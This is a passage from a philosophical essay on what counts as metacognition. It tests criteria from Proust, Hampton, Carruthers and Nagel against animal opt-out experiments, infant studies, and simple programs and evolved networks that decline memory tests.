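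A phone that works out its position from satellite signals and motion sensors typically stores a variance for its estimate and calculates the weights explicitly. If automatic combination is excluded, the phone would be a better candidate for metacognition than a person who judges the width of a block. The exclusion doesn't make the criterion any harder for machines to meet, and it may rule out some of what brains do.

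### A separate subsystem

Nagel bases her verdict on Proust's requirement that "an operative cognitive subsystem is evaluated or represented by another subsystem". This requirement is stricter than the narrow definition because a separate part of the system must do the monitoring, but looser because it also allows evaluation without representation.

Langland-Hassan describes Proust's model of how animals could meet this requirement. The model has two mechanisms, called adaptive accumulator modules. The first, here called the evidence counter, collects evidence for each possible answer, and the animal responds when the evidence for one answer gets far enough ahead. The second, here called the threshold setter, tracks how well the animal has done at a given threshold and adjusts the threshold accordingly.

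Suppose a monkey has to say whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse, and each glance favours the right answer 60 per cent of the time. If the monkey answers as soon as one option is two glances ahead, it will be right about 69 per cent of the time, after an average of about four glances. If the threshold setter has a target of 80 per cent, it will detect the shortfall and raise the required lead to three, which gives 77 per cent, and then to four, which gives 84 per cent. The monkey will then need an average of about 13 glances instead of four.

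The evidence counter takes the dots as input, while the threshold setter uses the outcomes of the counter's past answers. Multiplying the two bell curves involved no such separation. The noise-classifying program is a borderline case because it records its own successes but never changes its threshold of 0.6.

But adding a threshold setter to the program would take only a few more lines. In a doctoral thesis, Armand compares procedural metacognition to "a reliability thermostat", and the comparison fits Proust's model well. The threshold setter requires more evidence when accuracy is too low, much as a thermostat, one of the simplest control systems, turns on the heating when a room is too cold.

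The requirement could also exclude some of the infants and animals that a criterion should include. Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. The monkeys could instead choose a sure target, which gave about 80 per cent of the liquid they would get for a correct answer, and they chose it more often when the motion was harder to judge. In theory, they could do this using only a counter that tallies the evidence for each answer. Shea and colleagues describe a family of models in which confidence comes from the same evidence as the decision. In one of these, confidence depends on how far the evidence for the chosen answer exceeds the evidence for the other. If the count is 12 to 10, confidence is low, and a monkey that finds low confidence unattractive will take the sure reward without needing a further process to evaluate the counter.

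Fleming and Daw point out that if confidence and the decision come from the same evidence, it is hard to explain why experiments find differences between what affects people's performance and what affects their metacognition. But researchers still disagree about whether people have a separate mechanism for confidence, so it would be hasty to assume that monkeys, rats and infants all do. If rats turned out to read their confidence directly from the evidence, Proust's requirement would exclude them even though they passed the opt-out test. The narrow definition might still include them, because the state of the evidence is a property of the decision process.

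### Confidence or difficulty

Langland-Hassan doubts that even the threshold setter in Proust's model is about the animal's own cognition. It might be tracking how difficult the task is and setting the level of difficulty at which answering is worthwhile, in which case everything in the model would be about the task. Perner had already raised this idea about the opt-out test, suggesting that the animal may only be judging the trial to be hard.

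A defender can reply that the threshold setter tracks how difficult the task is for this monkey at this time, rather than the difficulty of the task itself. If the monkey's eyesight gets worse, its accuracy drops and the required lead goes up, even though the dots are the same. If the monkey then improves with practice, the required lead comes down again.

That doesn't settle the matter, because something can depend on the animal without being about it. Whether a tree is near depends on where the observer is standing, but she can see that it is near without thinking about herself. Also, "hard for me now" and "my answers are unreliable now" will nearly always be true together. The case of the wrong stored value distinguished the two readings of the prediction error, but no such case distinguishes these two very clearly.

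Shea's *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* offers a way to choose between these readings. Shea calls a feeling metacognitive if its functional role depends on the reliability or accuracy of a cognitive process. A signal of uncertainty, for example, makes a thinker more likely to stop and reflect or to look for more information. The threshold setter fits this description because it uses a record of right and wrong answers to change how answers are produced. This makes the self-directed reading reasonable, though someone could still redescribe each step in terms of difficulty.

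Proust can't give quite the same answer as Shea, because she denies that feelings of confidence are metarepresentations. She thinks metarepresenting requires concepts, including a concept of oneself. On her view, these feelings express properties of a thought's *vehicle* (the neural activity that carries it), not its content. Langland-Hassan objects that the accumulators are a computational model that a machine without neurons could run, so the threshold setter can't be responding to anything essentially neural.

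How long a decision took is not part of its content, but it isn't essentially neural either, since a machine can also take a long time. Shea and colleagues list the time a process takes to finish among the kinds of information that metacognition can use. So a system could meet their definition by representing how long its own process took. It would still fail Shea's test for metarepresentation, because the signal's correctness would not depend on the content of any other representation. The two conditions are easy to confuse, but a reply seems possible because Proust needs only something like the first, weaker one.

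### Fly-swatting

Langland-Hassan has another objection even if confidence signals do represent the animal's own states. If representing one's own mental states without concepts is enough for metacognition, then metacognition occurs wherever one cognitive process has the function of controlling, monitoring or calibrating another, and his examples of fly-swatting and jump-roping would count again. He thinks that this loses sight of the original goal of understanding how an organism is aware of its own mind. In a footnote, though, he calls the question far more delicate than he can address there.

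Defenders don't have to share that goal. Shea and colleagues mainly want to explain how cognitive control works, and for that purpose it doesn't matter if metacognition is common and unimpressive. But they chose a narrow definition because the broad one included too much, so they need some way to limit what counts as metacognition.

One way to tell whether an error signal is a metarepresentation is to ask what the brain uses it for. Suppose the brain predicts that the hand will be on the fly at a certain moment, and the senses show the hand two centimetres to the left. If the brain uses the mismatch to push the hand to the right, the teleosemantic account suggests that the signal has the first-order content that the hand is two centimetres too far left. If the brain uses the mismatch to improve its predictions for later swats, the content is that the prediction was off by two centimetres.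 By this standard, learning to swat involves metarepresentation, though a single swat need not.

*Reinforcement learning establishes a minimal metacognitive process to monitor and control* suggests that this is less absurd than it sounds. In the study, 80 people moved a robotic handle towards targets on a screen without being able to see their hand. Errors on one trial caused them to adjust their movements, and on the next trial they received a score, tied to money, for how much they had adjusted. The scores therefore evaluated their learning rather than the movement itself, and the experimenters could set them to encourage learning or discourage it. The study describes using such scores to regulate learning as a minimal form of metacognition.

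So the objection about fly-swatting only partly succeeds. Requiring a representation of one's own states does exclude some control of movement, provided that a signal's content depends on its use. But a lot of ordinary learning still meets the requirement, and two lines of code meet it for the same reason. A theorist who finds that unacceptable will have to add a further requirement.

Langland-Hassan suggests a different way to keep the animal experiments relevant while conceding that the animals are only judging difficulty. Some philosophers think that people often find out what they believe by looking at the world. For example, a person can find out whether she believes it is raining by considering whether it is raining. It is less obvious how she could find out this way that she has no opinion. Langland-Hassan proposes that she follows a rule: if the question is very difficult, believe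 that you do not know the answer. A sense of difficulty would then be an essential part of human self-knowledge, even if it is entirely about the task.

This makes a rat's sensitivity to difficulty much more interesting than its sensitivity to heat, but the rat no longer meets the criterion by itself. It would have one component of metacognition but lack the concept of knowledge needed to apply the rule. The noise-classifying program is in the same position, because it can also pick out the trials that are hard for it.

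## Requiring internal evidence, transfer or control

Psychologists who test animals have tried to tighten the criterion with conditions that experiments can check. They ask whether an animal's response rests on internal evidence, whether it transfers immediately to a new task, or whether the monitoring changes what the animal does next. Researchers can apply these conditions without first deciding what the animal's brain signals represent.

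### Public and private evidence

Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, distinguishes private evidence, which only the subject has, from public evidence, which an onlooker could use about as well. In Hampton's examples, a psychologist asked whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book has to search her memory, which nobody else can do for her. If a friend asks whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, she can say yes without searching, because she knows how much psychology she has studied and roughly what six-year-olds ask. The friend knows these things too.

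Hampton's definition of metacognition requires a behaviour that researchers can score, variation in how well it is performed, a second behaviour such as declining a test, and a check that the two behaviours are correlated. It doesn't require private evidence, so a student who spends the most time on the longest chapters can meet all four conditions using public evidence. In *Focusing the uncertainty*, Hampton defends a broad definition, arguing that it brings related findings together. The restriction to private evidence comes from others, such as Proust, who appeals to Hampton's work in ruling out responses that rest on cues in the animal's surroundings.

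Animals can't report what evidence they used, so Hampton argues by elimination. The dolphin Natua's difficult tones all lay just below 2,100 hertz, so Natua might have learned to associate tones in that range with bad outcomes. An animal might also notice its own hesitation and learn to decline whenever it hesitates. Or it might decline because no answer attracts it strongly. An experiment must exclude all of these explanations before Hampton considers it reasonable to infer, and then only tentatively, that the animal is using private evidence.

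### A peanut or a pellet

Hampton's 2001 experiment comes closest to excluding them. A rhesus monkey saw a picture on a touch screen and then waited for 12.5 to 200 seconds. The pictures came from a set of four that changed every day. On two-thirds of trials the monkey could then take a memory test or decline it, and on the rest it had to take it. The test was to pick out the picture it had seen before the wait. A correct choice earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned a food pellet, which monkeys like less than peanuts.

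The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on tests they had to take. On some trials Hampton showed no picture at the start, and the monkeys declined the great majority of these tests. They also declined more often after long delays. One of the two monkeys met the full standard, and its advantage on accepted tests grew as the delay lengthened. Shea and Heyes (2009) claim only that the study suggests at least one macaque can use metamemory, the monitoring of memory, to predict its own success.

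Because the pictures changed daily, the monkeys could not have learned which ones to avoid. They also chose whether to take the test before it appeared, so they could not have declined because they were hesitating over the answers, and no answer competed with declining. Hampton mentions one narrow exception. A monkey might recognise from its posture or arousal that it has been inattentive, and decline for that reason. However, this would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing a picture is what makes the monkey attentive. According to Crystal (2019), researchers came to regard Hampton's approach as the gold standard.

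Foote and Crystal's rats meet this standard less well. They too chose whether to take the test before it began, but nobody checked whether they would still decline sensibly when the noises had new lengths, so they may have been reacting to the noises themselves. The experiment therefore leaves open whether rats have private evidence.

### Two copies of a picture

A short program could also pass Hampton's test:

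```
copy_1 = store(picture)
copy_2 = store(picture)
wait()
if copy_1 == copy_2:
    take_test(copy_1)
else:
    decline()
```

Suppose the program's storage is unreliable. After a short wait, each copy has a 90 per cent chance of being intact; otherwise, it has been replaced by one of the four pictures at random. The program then declines 14 per cent of tests and gets 99.8 per cent of the rest right, compared with 92.5 per cent when it has to answer from the first copy. After a long wait, when each copy has only a 50 per cent chance of being intact, it declines 56 per cent of tests and gets 89 per cent of the rest right, compared with 62.5 per cent when it has to answer. If it never received a picture, both copies are random, and it declines 75 per cent of tests.

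This is the pattern that Hampton found. Nothing on the screen indicates whether the program should decline, it has no hesitation to observe, and it decides before the answers appear. By elimination, its evidence is private, which seems correct, because an onlooker could not tell whether the copies matched. Hampton calls the remaining mechanism "introspection" and allows that introspection might not require consciousness, but the word still suggests much more than the elimination can establish.

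Requiring private evidence excludes a system that declines whenever it meets a certain kind of noise, but not one that stores everything twice and compares the copies. Programmers have used similar comparisons for decades to detect damaged files.

### Fading traces

Monkeys may need even less than the two-copy program. In *Metacognition in animals*, Crystal and Foote (2009) explain Hampton's results with a model that J. David Smith and colleagues had published a year earlier. In this model, each response has a strength, and the animal makes the strongest one. Declining has the same modest strength on every trial because it has earned food in the past. The strength of answering depends on the animal's memory of the picture, which fades.

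Suppose the memory starts at a strength of 1 and halves every 50 seconds, while declining has a constant strength of 0.3. The memory's strength is 0.84 after 12.5 seconds, 0.5 after 50, 0.25 after 100 and 0.06 after 200, so the animal takes the test after the two shorter waits and declines after the two longer ones. Memories also vary from trial to trial. If one still has a strength of 0.35 after 100 seconds, the animal takes the test and is more likely than usual to be right, which makes it more accurate on the tests it accepts. When there was no picture, the most recent memory is from the previous trial and has nearly faded, so the animal declines.

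Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals: how do we know that they know?*, propose a model in which an animal perceives each stimulus with some error and makes whichever response has earned the most reward for stimuli that seemed similar. For Foote and Crystal's rats, declining the test earned no more on average than guessing, so the model predicts that they will decline when the noises are hardest to classify only if they slightly prefer a guaranteed reward to a gamble. They would have this preference if each extra pellet mattered a little less to them than the one before. With assumptions of this kind, the model reproduces both of the classic results in most opt-out tasks.

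Neither model requires the animal to know that it doesn't know. The fading-memory model's good fit doesn't prove that monkeys work this way, because the two-copy program fits the same results. But the model does raise a problem for the requirement of internal evidence. Memory strength is internal, so a monkey that declines because its memory is weak would meet the requirement, even though it might not represent the memory as weak. Crystal and Foote point out that all representations are internal, so if acting on one were enough, recognising a picture would be metacognition. They therefore require a second representation that operates on the first.

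In the fading-memory model, the tendency to decline comes from past rewards for declining, so one possible test is to give animals a "don't know" response that earns nothing. Michael Beran and colleagues did this in 2006 with monkeys that judged whether a display had more or fewer dots than a certain number. A correct answer earned a pellet, a wrong one brought a 20-second delay, and choosing a question mark simply started the next trial. The monkeys could still get more food over time by using the question mark. Suppose each trial takes 5 seconds, and half the trials are easy and half are pure guesswork. A monkey that always answers earns 1.5 pellets every 20 seconds, or 4.5 a minute. A monkey that skips the guesswork earns one pellet every 10 seconds, or 6 a minute. Crystal and Foote ran a fuller simulation and also found that a moderate tendency to skip earned the most food.

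The models explain some results less well than others. In another of Smith's experiments, a monkey judged how dense a display was and got feedback only after every fourth trial. It used the question mark slightly more on the sparse side than the model predicts, and Crystal and Foote need an extra parameter to fit where that use peaks. The models explain even less well the bets that a monkey places after it has answered, because answering is then no longer an option that could compete with the bet.

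Results from experiments without training are also hard to explain by a history of rewards. In *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, 120 monkeys each had a single trial in which a person appeared to hide food in an apparatus made of one or two tubes. Monkeys that saw the hiding tended to search in the right place, while those whose view was blocked often peered into a central spot where they could check both hiding places. The experimenters had not rewarded any monkey for peering. Hampton's point about competition may still apply, since a monkey that knows where the food is might go straight to it without looking elsewhere. Beran (2019) concludes that associative learning and external cues alone cannot explain the findings of the preceding decade, but adds that important challenges remain before one can accept that some animals are metacognitive.

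### Hunger and hesitation

The psychologist Nate Kornell has asked why an internal cognitive cue should be more special than hunger. Hunger is private and guides behaviour, but nobody thinks that a rat is metacognitive because it eats when it is hungry. A robot vacuum that returns to its dock when its battery runs low also responds to an internal state.

Ferrigno and colleagues (2019) draw on Kornell and Hampton to rank the ways an animal can evaluate its own cognition. The most basic way uses cues that the animal has learned to associate with reward. The next uses internal cues that go beyond such associations, and the highest consists of explicit, analytical judgements about one's own memory or abilities. Kornell's question arises for the internal cues. One can answer that hunger concerns the body, whereas a feeling of doubt concerns cognition. This is reasonable, but it means that the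 cue must be about cognition, and that being internal is not the important property. Requiring a representation of one's own states was supposed to settle whether a cue is about cognition.

Requiring internal evidence may also be too strict for people. Psychologists have found that people can't directly inspect how strong a memory is, and instead infer it from cues such as how familiar something seems or how easily it comes to mind. Some of these cues are people's own actions. Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, cite an analysis of 4,089 people in 76 datasets, which found that people who took longer to answer were less confident, with an average correlation of −0.24. In another study, people were more likely to feel they had nearly made a mistake when they had responded slowly, and this link was stronger if the muscles of the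 wrong hand had twitched first.

*Submetacognition* (2026) goes much further, arguing that people rarely if ever need to represent their own mental states to guide their actions flexibly. On this view, access to their own behaviour is enough, and they work out what they think as they go along by observing what they do. The paper extends an idea of the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argued that an ape can mislead a rival by tracking where the rival is looking, without representing what the rival thinks.

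If this is right, and one's own behaviour counts as public evidence, then the requirement of private evidence excludes adults. But the evidence for such a general claim is limited. A correlation of −0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in confidence, so most of the variation must come from something other than the time people take. And someone lying still in the dark can realise that she has forgotten a name. Even if her failed attempt to recall the name counts as behaviour, nobody else can observe it, so it is private evidence and the requirement does not exclude her.

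A more moderate reply is to count hesitation as internal evidence. Allritz and colleagues note that a wavering hand produces both a visible movement and a feeling of moving that only the animal has. They suggest that if people may use such cues, it is fair to let animals use them too. Under this reply, adults and perhaps some animals still meet the criterion, but so does a program that times itself and declines whenever it has taken more than two seconds.

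### From lines to pictures

Testing for transfer can show whether an animal has learned something more general than which stimuli to avoid. In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) worked with macaques that had already learned to bet on their perceptual judgements, such as which of nine lines was the longest. The monkeys then moved to a memory task, in which they had to find the one familiar picture among nine.

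The monkeys bet with tokens that they could later exchange for food. A risky bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while a safe bet always won one. A risky bet therefore wins more on average only if the chance of being right is above (1 + 3)/(3 + 3), or about 0.67. That threshold would be 0.33 if a wrong answer merely went unrewarded, as *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes it. Guessing among nine pictures succeeds 11 per cent of the time, so a monkey with no memory of the pictures should always bet safely.

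The monkeys' betting carried over to the memory task immediately. A monkey might have handled the lines with a rule such as "bet small when the two longest lines are nearly equal", but that rule wouldn't help it bet on its memory for pictures. Hampton notes, however, that the monkeys had answered more slowly when they were wrong and before small bets. An animal could learn to bet small after a slow answer, and this would work just as well with pictures as with lines.

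What the animal already knows determines how much of this the fading-memory model can explain. Crystal and Foote show that the model can account for new values of a familiar task, such as a longer delay. It can also account for a second task that the animal has practised without the option to decline, because the animal's answers in that task already have strengths that can compete with declining. If the task is wholly new, they have to assume that all the animal's answers are weak. The animal should then decline every trial, whereas one that monitors itself should decline only when it is likely to fail. But an animal can hardly tell when it is likely to fail until it has some skill at the task, and the model can treat that skill as a difference in strength. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate even when the task is new.

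The noise-classifying program fails a test of transfer. Its tallies are all for noises, so they would be useless if its task were to sort lights by brightness. This is the clearest success of any restriction drawn from animal research. But the program that times itself passes, and so does the two-copy program, because its copies can be of pictures, sounds or places.

Requiring transfer could exclude infants. A 20-month-old who asks for help when she has forgotten where a toy is may not ask when she has forgotten a word, but it would be odd to conclude that she wasn't monitoring her memory for the toy. The requirement could exclude adults too, because some evidence suggests that people's monitoring is partly specific to one kind of task. An ability that fails to transfer seems to be narrow, but it could still be metacognition.

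### Hot rooms and hard trials

Even perfect transfer is compatible with Perner's explanation that the animal simply judges that a trial is difficult. Comparing lines and remembering pictures can both be difficult, so an animal that had learned to bet safely on difficult trials would do so in both tasks. As Langland-Hassan explains, judging that a room is hot or that someone is attractive depends on the judge's own body and tastes, but nobody calls such judgements metacognitive.

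Langland-Hassan sees this as a problem for Proust's rule against cues in the surroundings. If difficulty is such a cue, the existing experiments break the rule. If it isn't, Proust needs to explain how difficulty differs from heat.

Hampton's experiment suggests one difference between difficulty and heat. A monkey may accept one trial and decline another with the same picture and the same delay, and it tends to be right about which to accept. Anyone with a thermometer can check whether a room is hot, but nobody could tell these two trials apart by examining the screen. Perner could reply that a feverish person also finds a room hot when nobody else does. But she is mistaken about the room, while a monkey that has forgotten the picture is right to treat the test as difficult. Difficulty is therefore more like the nearness of a tree than like heat, because it depends on the observer without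 being about her.

This doesn't help separate monkeys from machines. When its copies disagree, the two-copy program has also picked out a trial that is difficult only for it.

### Acting on the signal

Requiring control excludes monitoring that doesn't affect what the system does. A program that prints its confidence beside every answer but always answers would fail, though a programmer could fix this with a single `if` statement. The noise-classifying program and the two-copy program already meet the requirement.

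A stricter version would require the signal to change the subject's cognition, not just its choice of reward. Many opt-out results would not qualify, because declining a test doesn't change a monkey's memory. Looking down a tube would qualify, because it gives the monkey new information. So would asking for a hint, which Kornell and colleagues' monkeys learned to do when they would otherwise have had to solve a problem by trial and error. But a program that kept taking new readings of a noise until two in a row agreed would still pass.

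Subjects who are uncertain but can do nothing about it are a problem for both versions. Allritz and colleagues taught three chimpanzees to touch five pictures in a fixed order, then showed them two at a time and recorded how often their hands wavered. Such choices are generally harder when the pictures are close together in the order. All three chimpanzees wavered more on harder choices, although they were nearly always right and could not decline to choose. A monkey on a forced trial is in a similar position, as is a student who knows her answer is a guess but has run out of time.

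The obvious fix is to require only that the signal *would* change what the subject does if the subject had the chance to act on it. The student then qualifies, and the chimpanzees might. The program that prints its confidence still fails, because adding a button for declining would make no difference until someone rewrote the program, whereas a chimpanzee could learn to use the button without any rewiring. The relevant difference seems to be the ability to learn, which is not part of the control requirement.

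### A network that consults its own memory

When an animal declines a memory test, researchers have to infer the cause. Yamato, Suzuki and Arita (2022), in *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, avoided this problem by evolving an artificial neural network that declines memory tests and then examining its connections.

On each trial the network receives five binary digits, exactly one of which is a 1, followed by a run of zeros as the delay. On two-thirds of trials it can then decline the test for a reward of 0.3. If it takes the test, it receives all five possible patterns in random order and earns 1 for picking the original. It should therefore decline when it would only be guessing, because a blind guess succeeds 20 per cent of the time and taking the test is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 30 per cent.

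Yamato and colleagues allowed each network at most 16 neurons besides its seven inputs. They ran the evolution ten times, each time with 300 networks over 1,000 generations, letting the best performers reproduce with small random changes. One run produced a network that met their strictest criterion.

After a delay of 40 inputs, this network got 34 to 36 per cent of forced tests right, depending on the pattern. On the tests it chose to take, it got 76 to 84 per cent right. It declined about 74 per cent of tests. Yamato and colleagues checked how it would have answered those, and it would have been right only 18 to 22 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Declining raised its average reward at this delay from about 0.35 to 0.43.

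The network stores the pattern in the five connections that lead from its digit inputs to one neuron, which Yamato and colleagues call the core modulatory neuron. A modulatory neuron changes how readily other connections learn. Two other modulatory neurons switch on learning in these five connections while the pattern is present, so that the sign of each connection records whether its digit was 1 or 0. During the delay, their signals cancel out, which protects the memory. Random noise sometimes upsets this balance, and the connections then drift towards their minimum strength of −10, which erases the memory.

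When the time comes to choose, each of the five digit inputs receives the same value of 0.25, whatever the original pattern was, and a sixth input signals that a choice is due. Some simplified numbers illustrate what happens next. Suppose the connection for the 1 has a strength of 10, the other four have −10, and the choice signal adds 10. If the memory is intact, the core neuron receives

0.25 × (10 − 10 − 10 − 10 − 10) + 10 = 2.5.

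If all five connections have drifted to −10, it receives

0.25 × (−50) + 10 = −2.5.

A positive total means the memory is still there, and the network takes the test. A negative total makes the core neuron change the connections to the neuron for declining the test, and that neuron then becomes active.

The network clearly uses internal evidence, since its inputs at the moment of choice are the same on every trial apart from noise. The evidence it uses is also the memory itself. Some of the group's earlier networks declined patterns that were hard to remember, and others declined whenever something had disturbed their activity. Yamato and colleagues compare the latter to detecting a physiological state, which makes it much like detecting hunger. The new network also meets the requirement of control, at least in its weaker version, because the core neuron's signal changes what the network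 does, though it doesn't restore the memory.

It is less clear whether the network meets the strictest criterion, which requires a second-order representation. Yamato and colleagues locate this representation in the connections that the core neuron alters, because their state reflects whether the network still remembers the pattern. They say that a network that used the result of the memory check directly, without altering any connections, would behave the same way but would not represent the result. As with the two ways of writing the learning rule, the two networks differ only in their wiring. A reasonable objection is that the altered connections only pass on what the core neuron has already detected.

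With at most 23 neurons, the network is far smaller than the nervous system of *C. elegans*. It was hard to produce, since each run took about 90 million trials and only one run in ten succeeded, but anyone who has the finished design can copy it. Requiring transfer might exclude the network, because its memory holds five digits and Yamato and colleagues tested it on only one task. But the two-copy program, which is much simpler, would still qualify.

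## Requiring concepts of mental states

The two-copy program declines a memory test when its stored pictures disagree, but nothing in it classifies those pictures as memories. On the strict view, a system has metacognition only if it represents its own mental states *as* mental states, using concepts such as memory, belief or knowledge. Philosophers call this kind of thinking analytic metacognition. Proust contrasts it with procedural metacognition, in which a creature evaluates its own thinking through feelings such as confidence, without any concepts of mental states. The strict view does not count procedural metacognition as metacognition.

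The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist Josef Perner are the best-known defenders of the view that metacognition requires concepts of mental states. Proust reports that Perner uses "metacognition" to mean reflecting on one's own mental processes. Carruthers reaches the view through a theory of mindreading, the ability to attribute mental states to others. He thinks people learn about their own minds by turning this ability on themselves, with extra evidence such as inner speech and mental images. On this theory, a creature without mindreading can't think about its own knowledge.

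Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, state the definition a little more loosely. They accept that an animal might represent its uncertainty without the concept of uncertainty, much as someone can think "that might be dangerous" about a dark shape in the forest without realising it is a bear. But they still require the animal to represent its own cognition somehow, and they argue that the experiments give no reason to think any animal does.

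They also argue from evolution. Humans have always depended on learning from each other, so if our primate ancestors could improve their learning by monitoring it, natural selection should have made this monitoring fast and accurate. But people are rather bad at judging their own cognition, children acquire the ability late, and it varies between cultures and depends partly on teaching. By contrast, mindreading seems to appear in infancy in every culture. However, culture and teaching presumably have most effect on how people describe their minds and which strategies they adopt. A procedural ability could be old and accurate without improving those descriptions or strategies.

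### Risk and curiosity

Carruthers and Williams explain behavior in the opt-out test by estimates of risk. A monkey faced with two nearly equal lines imagines choosing each one. Both choices feel unpromising, because either will probably lead to a boring wait and no food. Moving on to the next trial feels better, so the monkey declines. It declines because it is uncertain, but it need not be aware of being uncertain. Carruthers and Williams think people in the same test decide the same way.

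Capuchin monkeys made little use of the option to decline when they had two answers to choose from, and researchers took this to show that capuchins lack metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that the monkeys might simply care less about risk. A guess succeeds half the time with two answers, but only about 17 per cent of the time with six. When Michael Beran and colleagues later gave capuchins six answers, the monkeys started declining difficult trials. This fits the risk account, but it also fits the idea that capuchins monitor their own uncertainty and act on it only when a guess is likely to be wrong.

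The same approach works for memory. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers suggests that a monkey follows the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever its memory image shows. The rule mentions the screen but not the memory. Carruthers and Williams add that having a memory just is acting differently than one would without it.

That seems right when a memory is either there or not. When the memory is present but poor, the monkey has an image it could act on, and something has to make it decline. Carruthers and Williams say that a degraded image makes declining feel better. The fading-memory model shows that this could happen without the monkey representing the quality of its memory. Their account is therefore possible, but the monkeys' choices don't establish it.

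Chimpanzees have passed a test of metacognition based on what they do after answering. They matched a picture to one they had seen earlier, and a correct answer released food at a dispenser some distance away, which they lost if they did not get there in time. They tended to set off early when they had answered correctly and to stay put when they had not. Carruthers and Williams reply that to do this, a chimpanzee only needs to judge that the picture it touched was on the screen before, which is a judgement about the picture rather than about its own mental state.

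Searching for information needs a different explanation. Carruthers treats curiosity as a feeling whose content is a question about the world. If curiosity were instead a desire to know, it would require the concept of knowledge. A monkey that didn't see which tube the food went into can't come up with the food's location. This makes it curious about where the food is, so it looks, and seeing the food ends the curiosity. The monkey's ignorance starts this process, but the monkey never represents itself as ignorant.

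Some animals clearly want information for its own sake. Pigeons and monkeys will accept a smaller reward to find out a few seconds early whether a reward is coming, although knowing doesn't affect the outcome. Human infants investigate surprising objects in ways that fit the surprise. Ten-month-olds who have seen an object apparently pass through a wall tend to bang it on a surface, while those who have seen it float in the air tend to drop it. If pigeons and ten-month-olds don't think about their own knowledge, a first-order drive for information must exist, and it could also explain why apes look down tubes.

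Proust asks whether a curious animal only detects that an answer is missing or compares its uncertainty with a threshold. If it compares its uncertainty, she thinks curiosity may be the same thing as procedural metacognition.

She also describes an experiment in which monkeys weighed uncertainty against possible losses. They earned tokens by classifying displays as sparse or dense, and lost them all if they made one mistake. Before classifying a display, they could cash in their tokens, but then they had to wait. If *p* is the chance of being right and *n* the number of tokens, a monkey that doesn't cash in loses (1 − *p*) × *n* tokens on average. With ten tokens, that is one token at *p* = 0.9 and four at *p* = 0.6, so cashing in makes more sense on hard trials. The monkeys cashed in mostly when they were uncertain.

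Proust points out that the monkeys couldn't have been avoiding the hard displays, because they had to classify them either way. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the monkeys just dislike certain stimuli. It is less effective against Carruthers, since a monkey that estimates risk would also choose to cash in on hard trials. Both accounts require a state in the monkey that varies with its chance of being right. They disagree about whether that state concerns the action or the monkey's own perception, but the monkey would make the same choices in both cases.

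### Six memories or twelve

Nagel defends the importance of concepts with evidence about people. Her main example is fluency, the feeling that a mental task is going easily. In a 1991 experiment, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six occasions when they had behaved assertively, which was fairly easy, or twelve, which was hard. Those who recalled twelve had twice as much evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive. Apparently they reasoned that if examples were so hard to find, they couldn't be very assertive.

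In a further experiment, people made their lists while listening to music, and the experimenters told some of them that the music interfered with this kind of recall. People who had struggled to produce twelve examples could now blame the music, and they no longer rated themselves as less assertive. Nagel concludes that the feeling of difficulty had affected their judgement only because they took it to be about their own remembering. She suggests that feelings such as fluency may always work this way, guiding thought only when a person connects them with a mental state like remembering or perceiving.

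The music result supports Nagel well, because a single sentence from the experimenter changed what the feeling meant. Another of her examples is less helpful. People normally find a trivia statement more believable when its colour makes it easy to read. After brief feedback in which the easy statements were false, they began to find easy statements less believable, including plain black ones that felt easy because they had appeared earlier. So people learn what fluency means, but they may not need concepts to do so. Nagel herself compares this learning to a cat's learning that the sound of a can opener means food, and the cat doesn't need to think about its hearing.

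The experiments therefore show that people can use concepts to reinterpret or ignore a feeling of difficulty, but not that the feeling has no effect without concepts. Experimenters can't tell a monkey that music is causing the feeling, so they can't use the same test to answer the question for animals. Nagel thinks much more evidence about animals is needed, but doubts that they have yet shown the flexibility that would require anything like human awareness of certainty.

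### Children who act on more than they can say

Infants seem to monitor their memory long before they can talk about it. In *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) tested whether 20-month-olds remembered which of two boxes held a toy. According to Fox News, 80 infants took part and waited between 3 and 12 seconds before choosing. Only some of them could ask a parent for help. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that after long delays, the two groups made about the same number of correct choices, but the infants who could ask for help made far fewer wrong ones.

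The infants' requests for help mostly replaced mistakes, which would not happen if they asked at random. Suppose that infants get 60 of 100 trials right without help. If they asked for help on 20 trials regardless of what they remembered, they would give up about 12 correct choices and avoid only about 8 mistakes.

In a study Proust describes, Goupil and Kouider tested even younger infants, aged 12 and 18 months. The infants pointed to the box where they thought a toy was, then reached inside. The toy was in a hidden pocket, so the experimenters could measure how long an infant kept searching before giving up. Search time depended on both the delay between hiding and pointing and whether the infant had pointed to the right box. Proust argues that memory strength can't explain this, because it should vary only with the delay. But memories can differ in strength after the same delay. A stronger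 memory could make an infant both more likely to point correctly and more willing to keep searching, much as in the fading-memory model.

Older children do well in a game version of the opt-out test. Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, analysed the choices of 17 children, most around four and a half. The children gave blue presents to one cartoon mouse and pink presents to another. The presents came in 20 shades, and the child could pass any of them to a helper who would find the right mouse. Children used the helper most for the middle shades, and more for shades they often got wrong (the correlation between accuracy and asking was −0.49). They got a sticker for every five presents however well they did, so asking for help earned them nothing extra. However, the experimenters had told them to use the helper if they didn't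 *know* the colour, and some of the children may have understood that word well enough to satisfy the strict view.

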